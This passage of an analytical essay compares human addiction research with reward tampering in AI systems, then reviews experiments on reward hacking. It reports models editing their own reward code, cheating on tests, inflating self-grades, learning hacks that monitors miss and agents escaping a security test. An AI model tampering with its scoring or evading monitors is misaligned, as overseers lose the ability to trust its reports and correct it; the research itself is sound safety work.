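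Capusan and colleagues suggest that differences between the societies explain the contrast. In a more unequal country like the United States, people with lower ability may get less education and suffer as a result. In Finland, where education and health care are more equally available, education may partly protect them.

That is possible, but the genetic data are weak evidence for it. In the larger set, education accounted for an estimated 55 per cent of the effect, with a standard error of 50 percentage points, so the true share could be anything from none to all. Many of the same variants affect both intelligence and education, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate and can make the estimates swing widely. The explanation also fits poorly with the last row of the table. In Finland, the effect of cognitive performance was strong after controlling for education as a whole, but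 disappeared after controlling for only the non-cognitive part.

In a simpler analysis of 5,424 Americans of both sexes, researchers combined each person's genetic variants into a single score for cognitive performance. People whose score was one standard deviation higher had 17% lower odds of an alcohol disorder, a modest difference in the expected direction. This score has the same weaknesses as the other genetic evidence.

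### Genes for trying cannabis and genes for addiction

If trying a drug and becoming addicted to it have different causes, they should also have partly different genetics. Davis, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined this for cannabis and alcohol in *Education shares distinct genetic influences with substance use and disorder*. Earlier studies had found that genes linked to more education tend to go with more use of both drugs but fewer use disorders.

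Cannabis use disorder had a genetic correlation of 0.82 with alcohol use disorder but only 0.35 with ever having used cannabis. Some of this gap may arise because both diagnoses came from medical records, while the information on trying cannabis came from surveys. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain if the same causes lead people to try a drug and to lose control of it.

Davis and colleagues then looked at the cognitive part of education, meaning the genetic influences that schooling shares with test performance. They used a statistical model to estimate how many genetic variants affect both this cognitive part and cannabis use, and how many of those affect both in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, they would match for about 50 per cent of the shared variants.

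| Trait compared with the cognitive part of education | Variants shared | Shared variants that push the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used cannabis | 63% | 71% |
| Cannabis use disorder | 82% | 38% |
| Amount of alcohol drunk | 55% | 48% |
| Alcohol use disorder | 59% | 38% |

So genetic variants linked to higher cognitive ability are usually also linked to a higher chance of trying cannabis, but a lower chance of becoming addicted to it. The British cohorts and the Nordic medical records show the same pattern.

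The 71 per cent figure is uncertain, however. Its standard deviation is 12 percentage points, so it is less than two standard deviations above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The contrast is also smaller for alcohol than for cannabis, perhaps because the study measured how much people drank rather than whether they had ever tried alcohol.

A second analysis gave the opposite result. Instead of estimating the balance across all variants, it picked out those with strong evidence of an effect on both traits. For the cognitive part of education and ever using cannabis, it found 36 such variants, and only 13 affected both traits in the same direction. For cannabis use disorder it found 54, and in 44 of them the version that favours cognitive ability also raises the risk of addiction. Chance could easily explain 13 out of 36, but not 44 out of 54.

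Davis and colleagues suggest that a few strong variants increase the risk while many more weak ones reduce it. They also warn that some of the same people supplied the data on both cognitive ability and cannabis use, which can distort this kind of analysis, though this overlap would not explain the result for addiction.

The two methods agreed about education as a whole, which is another reason for caution. For education as a whole, 34 of 41 variants had effects in the same direction for trying cannabis, but only 11 of 28 did for cannabis use disorder. The reversal appeared in both the cognitive and non-cognitive parts of education when the researchers separated them. Since these parts make up the whole, one would expect at least one of them to resemble it. An error in how the data record each variant's direction could produce such a reversal, so this needs checking before anyone bases a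 theory on the reversal.

The researchers also divided the genome into 2,495 regions and looked for those where the genetics of cognitive ability and cannabis were related. They found 17 for trying cannabis and 7 for cannabis use disorder, with no overlap. The lack of overlap is weak evidence that the two have separate causes, because a study that can detect only the regions with the strongest links may miss any that the two share. For alcohol, 5 regions were on both lists, far more than chance would produce, so the genetics of drinking and of alcohol disorders are not entirely separate.

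The genetic data are good evidence that trying cannabis and becoming addicted to it have partly different causes. They are much weaker evidence that cognitive ability encourages trying cannabis and prevents addiction, because that conclusion depends on the uncertain 71 per cent and on ignoring the strongest individual variants. The different causes may also be social. Genes that help people through school may lead them to places where cannabis is common and later to an income that reduces the harm. A study of genes and addiction only among people who have tried cannabis would be a more direct test, because it would remove genetic influences on starting.

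## Why intelligence protects people, and which reasons hold for learned agents

The studies of brothers and genes are consistent with intelligence giving people some protection from addiction, but they do not show how. Reasoning about consequences could also protect a learned agent, but a good salary or concerned parents could not. Some effects of intelligence may increase the risk, because curiosity and skill bring people into contact with drugs.

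### Foreseeing a change of goals

Hibbard says he avoids methamphetamine because he can foresee how it would change what he values. This foresight works best before the first dose, while a person still judges the drug by their original values.

The human evidence for this explanation is mixed. Among the American veterans, the link between higher scores and less habitual use was stronger for cocaine than for cannabis, as one would expect if intelligent men foresaw which drug was more dangerous. But intelligent British women were more likely than others to try cocaine, and Swedish men with high IQs were not clearly better protected from alcohol disorders than their brothers with medium IQs. Perhaps learning that a drug is addictive does not take much intelligence, so more intelligence adds little beyond a certain point.

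Foresight protects an agent only if the agent correctly predicts how hijacking its reward would change it and cares about something that the change would damage. A capable AI system may well be able to make this prediction, because language models train on text that includes research on reinforcement learning and can describe how reward would alter them. It is much less clear whether the system has goals that the change would damage. Better foresight should make it tamper less with its reward if training has given it goals about the world, as Turner expects, but not if it aims at reward.

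### Patience and self-control

Drugs usually bring pleasure or relief at once and do their harm later, so patient people should find them easier to refuse. Psychologists measure patience by offering choices such as 50 dollars today or 100 dollars in a year. They say that people who often take the smaller, earlier sum discount delayed rewards steeply.

*Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and the discounting of delayed rewards. More intelligent people are more patient on average, but intelligence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in patience. People with addictions are less patient. Another meta-analysis, *Delayed Reward Discounting and Addictive Behavior*, found steeper discounting in people with addictive behaviour, by 0.61 standard deviations in studies of clinical samples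 and 0.45 in other studies.

Patience is probably a minor part of the explanation. If intelligence were linked to addiction only through discounting, these figures suggest that people with an addiction would score about 0.23 × 0.61 = 0.14 standard deviations lower on intelligence tests, or 2 IQ points. The Danish men who developed alcohol disorders had scored 10 points lower than the others at conscription. The estimate is rough, because noise in tests of discounting makes it too low and addiction may itself make people impatient, which would make it too high.

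Self-control is a broader trait, and it predicts addiction independently of IQ. Moffitt and Ross (2011), in *Comments on "Crime and the Family"*, describe the Dunedin study, in which parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves rated about 1,000 children between the ages of 3 and 11 on problems such as acting without thinking and giving up easily. At 32, 10 per cent of the fifth with the lowest childhood self-control were dependent on several substances, compared with 3 per cent of the fifth with the highest. Children with more self-control also tended to have higher IQs and better-off families, but self-control still predicted dependence after adjustment for both. A later review by the Dunedin team, *The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*, ranks childhood self-control above both IQ and social class as a predictor of adult addiction.

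Part of the effect seems to come from early decisions. According to Duke University's research summary, *A gradient of childhood-self control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011), children with low self-control were more likely to start smoking, leave school without qualifications or become parents as teenagers. Even those who avoided all three had worse outcomes at 32 than people with more self-control. Family background does not fully explain the effect either. In 504 pairs of British fraternal twins, the twin with poorer self-control at five was more likely to have started smoking by 12.

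In Britain, higher self-control and higher intelligence are both clearly associated with less smoking. *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life* (Daly, Egan and colleagues, 2016) used teachers' ratings of 21,132 children in the 1958 and 1970 cohorts and found that low self-control in childhood predicted smoking into middle age. In the same cohorts, however, children with higher IQs were more likely to try illegal drugs.

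The evidence that self-control prevents addiction is weaker than the Dunedin figures suggest. *Childhood self-control and adult outcomes*, by Fergusson, Boden and Horwood, repeated the analysis in the Christchurch cohort. Children with less self-control were again more likely to become dependent on nicotine, alcohol or illicit drugs by 30, and adjusting for sex, class and IQ made little difference. But when the researchers also adjusted for conduct problems such as aggression and defiance, self-control no longer clearly predicted dependence on any of the three.

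Self-control and conduct problems had a correlation of −0.76 in this cohort, which makes their effects hard to separate. In an ordinary regression with only these two predictors, a correlation this high makes the margin of error for each effect about 1.5 times as large as it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. The Christchurch result may therefore mean that self-control does not matter once a child's conduct is known, or that the study could not separate their effects.

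Laboratory tests of self-control measure executive function, a set of mental skills that includes switching between tasks and resisting a habitual response. CU Boulder's *Teens prone to drug experimentation won’t necessarily become addicted* (2017) describes a study by Daniel Gustavson and colleagues of 846 twins, who reported their use of 15 substances at age 17 and took nine tests of executive function. Those with poor executive function had used more substances and used them more often. The gap had narrowed by age 23, and they did not show more signs of dependence at either age.

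Intelligence shows almost the reverse pattern. If the twin study is right, executive function cannot explain how intelligence protects people after they start using substances. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Substance Use* also found that everyday problems with executive function at 12 or 13 predicted substance use a year later, and cited evidence that such problems predict early or escalating use better than they predict later dependence. The disagreement with the Dunedin study may arise because adults who rate a child's self-control see how the child behaves when bored or angry, which a laboratory task may not capture. The twins were also only 23 when last tested, and some people become dependent later.

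Patience would affect an AI system differently. In reinforcement learning, it corresponds to the discount factor γ, the weight an agent gives to each later step. Developers normally choose γ, so it does not rise automatically with capability. A higher γ also makes some shortcuts more attractive. For example, if honest work earns 1 point per step forever, while tampering earns nothing during 30 steps of preparation and 10 points per step after that, tampering is worth more to the agent only when γ is high enough.

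| Discount factor | Value of honest work | Value of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 740 |

The agent works honestly if it is impatient, but tampers with its reward once its discount factor γ exceeds about 0.93, the point at which γ³⁰ exceeds 0.1. Patience protects people because the drug's pleasure comes first and its harm comes later. If hijacking a reward signal takes long preparation and then yields reward indefinitely, patience makes an agent more likely to do it.

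### Curiosity and exploration

Intelligent people tend to be more open to new experiences, which probably helps explain why those in the British cohorts were more likely to try drugs. Curiosity leads people to try a drug but gives them no obvious reason to keep taking it.

Trained agents have to explore, because they cannot learn that an action earns reward unless they try it. The chance that exploration leads an agent to tamper with its reward depends on the chance in each training episode and the number of episodes. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in each of 100,000 episodes, there is about a 10 per cent chance that it will tamper at least once. If the chance per episode is one in 10,000, it will almost certainly tamper at least once, and the expected number of times is ten.

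A more capable system can explore more effectively than by choosing actions at random. It may read the code that scores its work, notice a file it can edit and test whether the edit has any effect. More capable systems should therefore be more likely to hijack their reward at least once, unless developers also make the scoring code harder to reach. Curiosity is also riskier for a system in training than for many people. Someone can smoke cannabis once and then lose interest, but training would reinforce even an idle experiment that earned a high reward.

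### What an addict stands to lose

People with good jobs, savings and close relationships have more to lose from addiction. This could help explain why IQ made little difference to alcohol-related harm among Swedish conscripts with similar jobs and incomes, and why people in the British 1958 cohort who had married young used fewer drugs.

The more someone has to lose, the lower the risk of addiction they should accept when deciding whether to try a drug. Suppose trying it is worth 1 unit of enjoyment. For someone who would lose 20 units to addiction, trying the drug is worthwhile only if the chance of addiction is below 5 per cent. For someone who would lose 100 units, the chance must be below 1 per cent. Intelligence can help people acquire things worth protecting, but they can also use it to convince themselves that their own chance of addiction is low.

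Having a lot to lose does not always keep people from relapsing. *Substance Use Disorder in Physicians after Completion of Training in Anesthesiology* (Warner, Berge and colleagues, 2020) studied anaesthetists. Of 487 who survived a first episode of substance use disorder, 69 per cent had action taken against their medical licences, and 29 per cent lost them. Yet an estimated 38 per cent of survivors relapse within 30 years. The study has no comparison group with less to lose, so it does not show how many more would have relapsed without the threat to their licences.

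An AI system has no career or marriage to lose, so it has something to lose by tampering with its reward only if tampering would defeat a goal it has, or if its developers penalise it when they notice. As capability rises, a present-goal agent has more to lose because it can achieve more, but the threat of a penalty deters a reward-maximising agent less if the agent also gets better at hiding its tampering.

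### Law, family and treatment

Other people can protect someone who cannot protect themselves. Families hide alcohol, employers test for drugs and courts order treatment. Intelligent people may have more of this support or use it better, but studies of intelligence and addiction rarely measure it.

Close supervision may help addicted doctors recover. Skipper, Campbell and DuPont (2009), in *Anesthesiologists with substance use disorders*, followed anaesthetists in 16 state programmes that treat and monitor addicted doctors. Over five years, the anaesthetists had no higher rates of death or relapse than other doctors in the programmes. But the study had no comparison group outside the programmes, so it does not show how much the monitoring helped. Later national data from Warner and colleagues show no clear improvement over time. They estimated that 35 per cent of anaesthetists whose problem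 began between 1977 and 1994 relapsed within 15 years, against 31 per cent of those whose problem began later, a difference that could be due to chance.

Supervision also changes how many cases come to light. *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesiology Residents, 1975–2009* (Warner, Berge and colleagues, 2013) studied doctors training as anaesthetists. Programme directors or others detected drug use during training in 88 per cent of the known cases, typically within about four months of first use. The rate of known disorders was 2.16 per 1,000 trainees a year, nearly three times the 0.75 among fully trained anaesthetists. Yet deaths from substance use were about equally common in the two groups, at 15.7 and 14.2 per 100,000 a year. Much of the difference in known disorders may therefore come from closer observation of trainees, although identifying high-risk doctors early could also leave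 a lower-risk group after training.

Of the 601 known cases among fully trained anaesthetists, 114 had died of substance use. The certifying board had no earlier record of a problem for 113 of the 114.

Developers can supervise an AI system more closely than a hospital supervises a doctor. They can log its actions, keep the scoring code on a separate machine and return to an earlier version if training goes wrong. These safeguards don't depend on the system's intelligence, but they weaken if the system gets better at hiding tampering while the monitoring stays the same.

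### Doctors with drugs at hand

Doctors are a useful test because they are able, know a lot about drugs and have a lot to lose, but many can also get drugs easily. *Fatal Drug Overdose Risks of Health Care Workers in the United States* (2023) followed 176,000 health care workers and 1.66 million other workers from 2008 to 2019. The table gives yearly overdose deaths, standardised by age and sex. The figures for other workers, nurses and support workers come from *Healthcare workers face higher risk of fatal drug overdose* in Becker's Hospital Review. The hazard ratios are also adjusted for education, income, marriage and other characteristics.

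| Group | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Adjusted hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers outside health care | 7.3 | 1 (comparison) | |
| Physicians | 2.3 | 0.61 | 0.19–1.93 |
| Registered nurses | 11 | 2.22 | 1.57–3.13 |
| Health care support workers | 14.6 | 1.60 | 1.19–2.16 |
| Social or behavioural health workers | 15.5 | 2.55 | 1.74–3.73 |

Physicians died of overdoses at about a third of the rate of workers outside health care. After adjustment for social position, the difference is smaller and very uncertain, and physicians' risk could be anywhere from a fifth of the other workers' risk to nearly twice it.

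Nurses also handle drugs, and their higher risk suggests that access matters. But social and behavioural health workers had the highest risk, and most of them do not handle drugs at work. Stressful work could explain this, or people with first-hand experience of addiction may choose these jobs, so comparing occupations cannot isolate the effect of access.

*Cause-specific Mortality Risks of Anesthesiologists* (Alexander, Checkoway and colleagues, 2000) compared 40,242 American anaesthetists with 40,211 general internists, who have similar training but spend little time in operating theatres. Between 1979 and 1995, the anaesthetists were 2.79 times as likely as the internists to die from drug-related causes. The gap was widest in the first five years after medical school. Education about drug abuse in the 1980s did not visibly reduce it.

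The two groups of doctors probably differ little in intelligence, and both know that opioids are addictive. But the anaesthetists had fentanyl, a powerful opioid, within reach every working day. Of the trained anaesthetists whose drugs Warner and colleagues could identify in the first episode of a disorder, 55 per cent had used opioids and a third had used fentanyl. A survey they cite found a much smaller difference for alcohol, which everyone can buy. About 18 per cent of anaesthetists had signs of alcohol abuse or dependence, compared with 15 per cent of doctors in general.

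Still, access may not explain the whole difference in deaths. Some doctors may choose anaesthesia because drugs interest them. The drug-related deaths also include suicides, and an anaesthetist who wants to die knows how to use the drugs at hand, whether or not they are addicted.

Male anaesthetists died of accidental poisoning at 1.34 times the rate of the general population (interval 0.92 to 1.87). That is not clearly higher, but their death rates from almost every other cause were well below average. Whatever usually keeps doctors healthier than other people did not make these men safer from accidental poisoning.

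Most anaesthetists nevertheless work with powerful opioids for decades without developing a known substance use disorder. Warner and colleagues estimated that 1.6 per cent of those who finished training without such a disorder would develop one over the next 30 years. This figure counts only cases that led to death or a report to the certifying board, so the true share is higher. It also cannot be compared with surveys of the public that include milder disorders.

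Doctors get access to drugs through their jobs, but an AI system that is good at programming may be able to give itself access to the program that scores it. If AI systems are inclined to tamper with their scoring and the safeguards do not improve, successful tampering should therefore become more common as the systems become more capable. For systems without that inclination, the example of anaesthetists offers some hope, because most anaesthetists do not appear to misuse the drugs they can easily get.

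### Patients who could stimulate their own brains

Literal wireheading has happened to a few people. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in patients' brains and in 1963 described two who could trigger the current themselves. A man with narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep suddenly, preferred a button that stimulated the septal area of his brain. He said it made him alert and felt like the build-up to an orgasm. A man with epilepsy most often pressed a button that made him feel he was about to recover a memory, even though he found this frustrating rather than enjoyable.

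In 1972 Heath and a colleague described a third man, who pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected it. Heath was using the current to try to make the man heterosexual, and later writers have condemned the experiment.

In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported the clearest case of capture. Surgeons had placed an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that the current also produced erotic sensations, and eventually she was stimulating herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial and tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

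All these patients were ill before they received electrodes, and there were far too few to compare by intelligence. But the woman's case shows that someone can understand what a reward signal is doing to her, ask for help resisting it and still go back to it. Her foresight helped her only while her family held the device.

### A signal that prediction cannot cancel

A model published by the neuroscientist David Redish in 2004 offers an explanation for why understanding may not be enough. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, summarise it and adapt it to machines. Redish assumed that a drug adds a surge, D, to the prediction error (the gap between reward and expectation), and that no expectation can cancel this surge. In simplified form, the rule is

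error = the larger of (reward − expectation + D) and D.

The error can therefore never fall below D. Suppose a drug gives an ordinary reward of 10, D is 2, and the expectation rises by a tenth of the error with each dose. Starting from zero, the expectation reaches 10 after about 17 doses. A non-drug reward of 10 would raise it no further, but the drug keeps adding 0.2 per dose. After another 200 doses the expectation passes 50, so the drug outranks a job or a friendship worth 50 to the person.

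Better prediction does not protect an agent in this model, because the surge does not depend on how accurate the prediction is. Faster learning makes matters worse. If the expectation rose by a fifth of the error with each dose, it would climb from 10 to 50 in 100 doses instead of 200. An IQ test does not measure how fast the dopamine system learns, so this does not mean that intelligent people become addicted faster. The model implies that the best protection is to avoid the drug or stop early.

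Experiments have contradicted part of Redish's model. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts food usually learns little about a light added later, because the tone leaves no prediction error to learn from. If a drug always produces an error, the rat should learn about the light anyway. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that the first cue still prevented learning about the second. Cocaine therefore does not always act as Redish assumed, although his model may still describe some drugs, doses or stages of addiction.

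### Snakes that eat drugs

Behzadan and colleagues looked for addiction in artificial agents that played Snake, a game in which a snake grows longer as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Their agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The snake started with a length of 4 on an 8 × 8 grid, which left 60 squares to fill.

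An ordinary seed gave 20 points and made the snake one square longer. A "drug" immediately gave *k* times as many points, but it made the snake *u* squares longer, which made the rest of the game harder. The researchers trained agents in three versions of the game, repeated the training 20 times for each and then ran 100 test games.

| Version | Points per drug | Growth per drug | Points per square of growth |
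|---|---|---|---|
| Drug has no effect | 0 | 0 | – |
| Weak drug | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Strong drug | 120 | 8 | 15 |
| Ordinary seed, for comparison | 20 | 1 | 20 |

An agent that could fill the whole grid would score highest by eating seeds, at 20 points for each square. In both versions with a working drug, the agents scored lower than agents on which the drug had no effect, and they ate slightly more drugs than seeds. Behzadan and colleagues take this as a sign that addictive wireheading can arise in trained agents.

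The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The difference between the numbers of drugs and seeds eaten was not significant, and an agent that ate whatever was nearest would eat about equal numbers of each. The researchers suggest that the agents were stuck in a mediocre strategy, which more exploration could fix. An undertrained agent would behave in much the same way.

The paper also derives a condition under which addiction should be certain. The immediate gain from the drug has to outweigh everything the snake could earn later, which requires

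(*k* − 1)/γ > *n*² − *L*,

where *n* is the width of the grid and *L* the snake's starting length. Behzadan and colleagues write that the strong drug meets this condition. With *k* = 6 and γ = 0.9, however, the left side is 5.6 and the right side is 60. The drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds. A further condition, that the drug must be worth less than its growth in length, means that it would also have to make the snake more than 55 squares longer, and almost fill the grid in one bite. Agents could still come to prefer the drug without meeting the condition, but the experiment does not test the derivation.

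A deeper problem with the comparison to addiction is that the drug in Snake is only a larger immediate reward, which the agent can learn to expect. It lacks the surge that prediction cannot cancel, which distinguishes Redish's model from ordinary learning. The paper defines addiction as choosing the drug because it has a higher estimated value, even though it leads to a worse position. But that estimate already includes future rewards, discounted by γ. If the estimate is correct, an agent that takes the drug is maximising what its designers told it to maximise. It takes the drug because it is impatient, and would stop if γ were raised enough.

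A trained system can be captured even without Redish's surge. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 in 10,000 of tampering in each episode, and each success raises those odds by 10 per cent. If nothing else changes the odds, they will be even after about 97 successes. Reaching that point would take about 110,000 episodes, roughly half of them spent on the first seven successes. Once tampering becomes common, the system's expectation of reward may catch up and the learning signal may shrink, but by then training has established the behaviour. With starting odds of 1 in 1,000, the whole process would take about a tenth as long, so early curiosity can matter more than anything the system understands later.

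### People learn all the time, but most AI systems do not

A person's brain is still learning when they take a drug, so every dose can change their next decision. Developers usually fix an AI system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after training and before release. If the released system tampers with a score, the reward doesn't change its weights unless developers use the episode in later training, so the system can try the shortcut without forming a habit. If it keeps notes between tasks, though, it could still read about the shortcut later.

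Reward hijacking is a greater danger for a learned agent during training than for any one person, because many copies of the agent may attempt tasks at the same time and contribute to the same update. A shortcut that one copy finds can therefore change all of them. If developers notice the problem, they can return to an earlier version of the agent, which an addicted person cannot do with their brain.

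People also share a reward system that evolution built, and even very intelligent people can't rewrite it by thinking. They can take a drug, but the body limits its effect and makes them ill if they take too much. An AI system that gained control of its scoring program could set its reward to any number the program allows, without getting ill.

The range of human ability is narrow, too. About 95 per cent of people have IQs between 70 and 130, and their brains work in much the same way. A trend within that range is weak evidence about an agent that can do things no person can, especially if greater ability gives it access to reward machinery it could not reach before. The human evidence is most useful for working out which mechanisms to test in AI systems, and these mechanisms lead to different predictions.

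| Mechanism | What it requires | Does a trained AI system meet this? | Prediction as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing a change of goals | A correct prediction, and goals that tampering would damage | Probably the prediction; the goals are uncertain | Fewer attempts if its goals concern the world; no such fall if it aims at reward |
| Patience and self-control | A quick gain with a later cost | Depends on the shortcut and on how developers set its discounting | No automatic change; more patience means fewer impulsive shortcuts but more that take long preparation |
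| Curiosity | Freedom to explore | Yes, during training | More first attempts |
| Something to lose | A loss that matters to the agent | Only if its goals or a penalty provide one | Stronger protection if it cares about the task; weaker if it only fears detection |
| Outside control | Overseers who notice tampering and can stop it | Yes, if developers provide them | Weaker protection unless monitoring improves too |
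| Skill and access | Reward machinery within reach | Depends on how well developers isolate it | More attempts succeed |
| Learning after contact | Reward that changes later behaviour | Yes in training, usually not after release | Earlier capture if the system finds shortcuts sooner; little lasting capture while the weights stay fixed |

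## Tests on AI systems of different capability

More capable AI systems have gamed their scores more often in several experiments but not in others. How developers train a system seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is. In one OpenAI training run, later versions of the model were more likely than earlier ones to do what they predicted would score well, even against the developer's wishes. But an attempt to reproduce this result with another model showed no such change, and Anthropic has released more capable models that game their tasks less than an earlier one did.

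### Early history, 2022 to 2024

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran one of the first direct tests in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulated settings, including road traffic and an epidemic, using rewards that differed slightly from what a designer would want. One traffic reward, for example, measured the average speed of cars instead of how long journeys took. The researchers varied the agents' capability by, for example, using larger neural networks or training them for longer. More capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on while doing worse at the intended task. In some cases, performance on the intended task dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

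Those agents exploited a badly chosen reward without tampering with the mechanism that produced it. To study reward tampering, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code for its own reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14 per cent. A model that had not been trained on the gameable tasks never did so in 100,000 trials, although at the first model's rate it would have done so about 137 times. Both models had the same opportunity, so the difference probably came from rewarding the first model for smaller tricks.

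### Ability, inclination and opportunity

A system tampers with its reward only if it can reach the scoring mechanism (opportunity), tries to tamper with it (inclination) and succeeds (ability). A change in how often systems tamper can come from a change in any of the three.

Here is an invented example in which a newer model is less inclined to tamper but better at it.

| | Older model | Newer model |
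|---|---|---|
| Tasks with access to the scoring code | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts to tamper | 200 | 100 |
| Successful attempts | 20 | 60 |

The newer model tries to tamper half as often as the older one but succeeds three times as often. A test has to count both attempts and successes to show that the newer model is less inclined to tamper but does more damage.

Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025) built a benchmark called *ImpossibleBench* from coding tasks whose automatic tests contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions cannot pass, so the pass rate measures successful cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, and stronger models generally had higher pass rates. The rate leaves out failed attempts to cheat, so it depends on a model's ability to cheat as well as its inclination, and stronger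 models may simply be better at cheating.

Cheating on the benchmark also depended heavily on opportunity. When the researchers hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, although the models' ability had not changed.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting made tampering so easy that it took almost no ability. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements:

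- An external score of the model's answer was its reward.
- The model also graded its own answer, but the external score was still its reward.
- The model's own grade was its reward, so it could earn the maximum by giving itself full marks.

When the Llama model's own grades set its reward, its reward for summaries soon reached about 0.95 out of 1, but their true score stayed at about 0.05. When the external score set the reward, the true score was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the gap between the model's average grade and the true score, reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews.

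Those figures overstate the effect of the reward. Models whose grades did not affect their reward also inflated them by about 0.55 on summaries, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. The true score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, so a good summary could score low and an honest grade could look inflated. Comparing the two kinds of self-grading largely avoids this problem, because both used the same true score.

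The two models are about the same size, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of capability. Africa and Ting's proof suggests one way greater capability could protect against wireheading. If honest work earns at most *r* per step, wireheading earns at least 1 − *r* more. That advantage is at least 0.8 for a model that earns 0.2 honestly, but it could be as small as 0.05 for one that earns 0.95, and a modest penalty could then outweigh it. A model can also learn to do the task while cheating, as Mistral did when it got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

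Chance also affects what a model learns from rewarding itself. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen3.5-2B, using its own ratings from 0 to 9 as the reward for its answers. The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so the training did not directly reward the model for choosing high ratings. Zhong ran the training 60 times with the same prompts in the same order, using two wordings of the request for a rating. One of the resulting models learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. Others claimed to have feelings or wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. A single training run may therefore not predict well what the same method would produce next time, at least for a model this small.

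### Comparing one generation with the next

Developers test each new model before releasing it, and some publish how often it games its tasks. The results are mixed. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more capable than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that they were 65 per cent less likely to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them.

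OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of the opposite trend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites tests of it by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In August 2026, METR also concluded that agents that had broken out of an OpenAI security test seemed mainly interested in finding out how the test was scored.

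*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) says that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable. It also notes that the published test results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 still include reward hacking. Reward hacking has therefore not disappeared, despite the fall that Anthropic reported in 2025.

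These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of capability, because a new generation usually also differs from the last in its amount of reinforcement learning, the tasks it practised on and its safety training. Suppose greater capability doubles the odds that a model games a task, and extra reinforcement learning doubles them again. If safety training then divides the odds by six, the new model's odds are 2 × 2 / 6, or about two-thirds, of the old model's. If another developer's safety training only halves the odds, its new model's odds are twice the old model's. The first developer would report a decrease in gaming and the second an increase, even though capability had the same effect in both cases.

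Safety training can also make gaming harder to detect. Hu and colleagues explain that if developers penalise every hack an automated monitor catches, the model may learn hacks the monitor misses. The reported rate would then fall further than the true rate. Models can consider how they will be graded without mentioning it. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of this in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

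A good choice in a test may not show that a model would choose well under other conditions. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model sided with users, as its developers wanted, but did so because it expected graders to reward that answer. It would no longer have that reason if it expected a different grader.

### Stages of one training run

Højmark and colleagues reduced some of these problems by comparing four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a single reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The checkpoints share a developer and a starting model, so differences between developers cannot explain the results.

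The researchers wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. A model that aims to score well normally behaves just like one that aims to do what its developer wants, because the grader mostly rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave the models false beliefs that made the grader's rewards conflict with the developer's wishes.

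The researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. These documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy then used single quotation marks more often than the second, the checkpoint was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

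The two authorities had to conflict because, in early trials where the documents described what only one authority wanted, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also kept descriptions of how AI models behave out of the documents, so that the models could not simply imitate them.

The size of the effect is a difference in log odds. Let R₁ be how often a model uses a certain style when it believes the grader wants it and the other authority does not. Let R₂ be how often it uses the style when it believes the reverse. The gap is

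gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's belief, and a gap of zero means that swapping the beliefs makes no difference. The gap is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so the researchers can compare a style the model nearly always uses with one it seldom uses.

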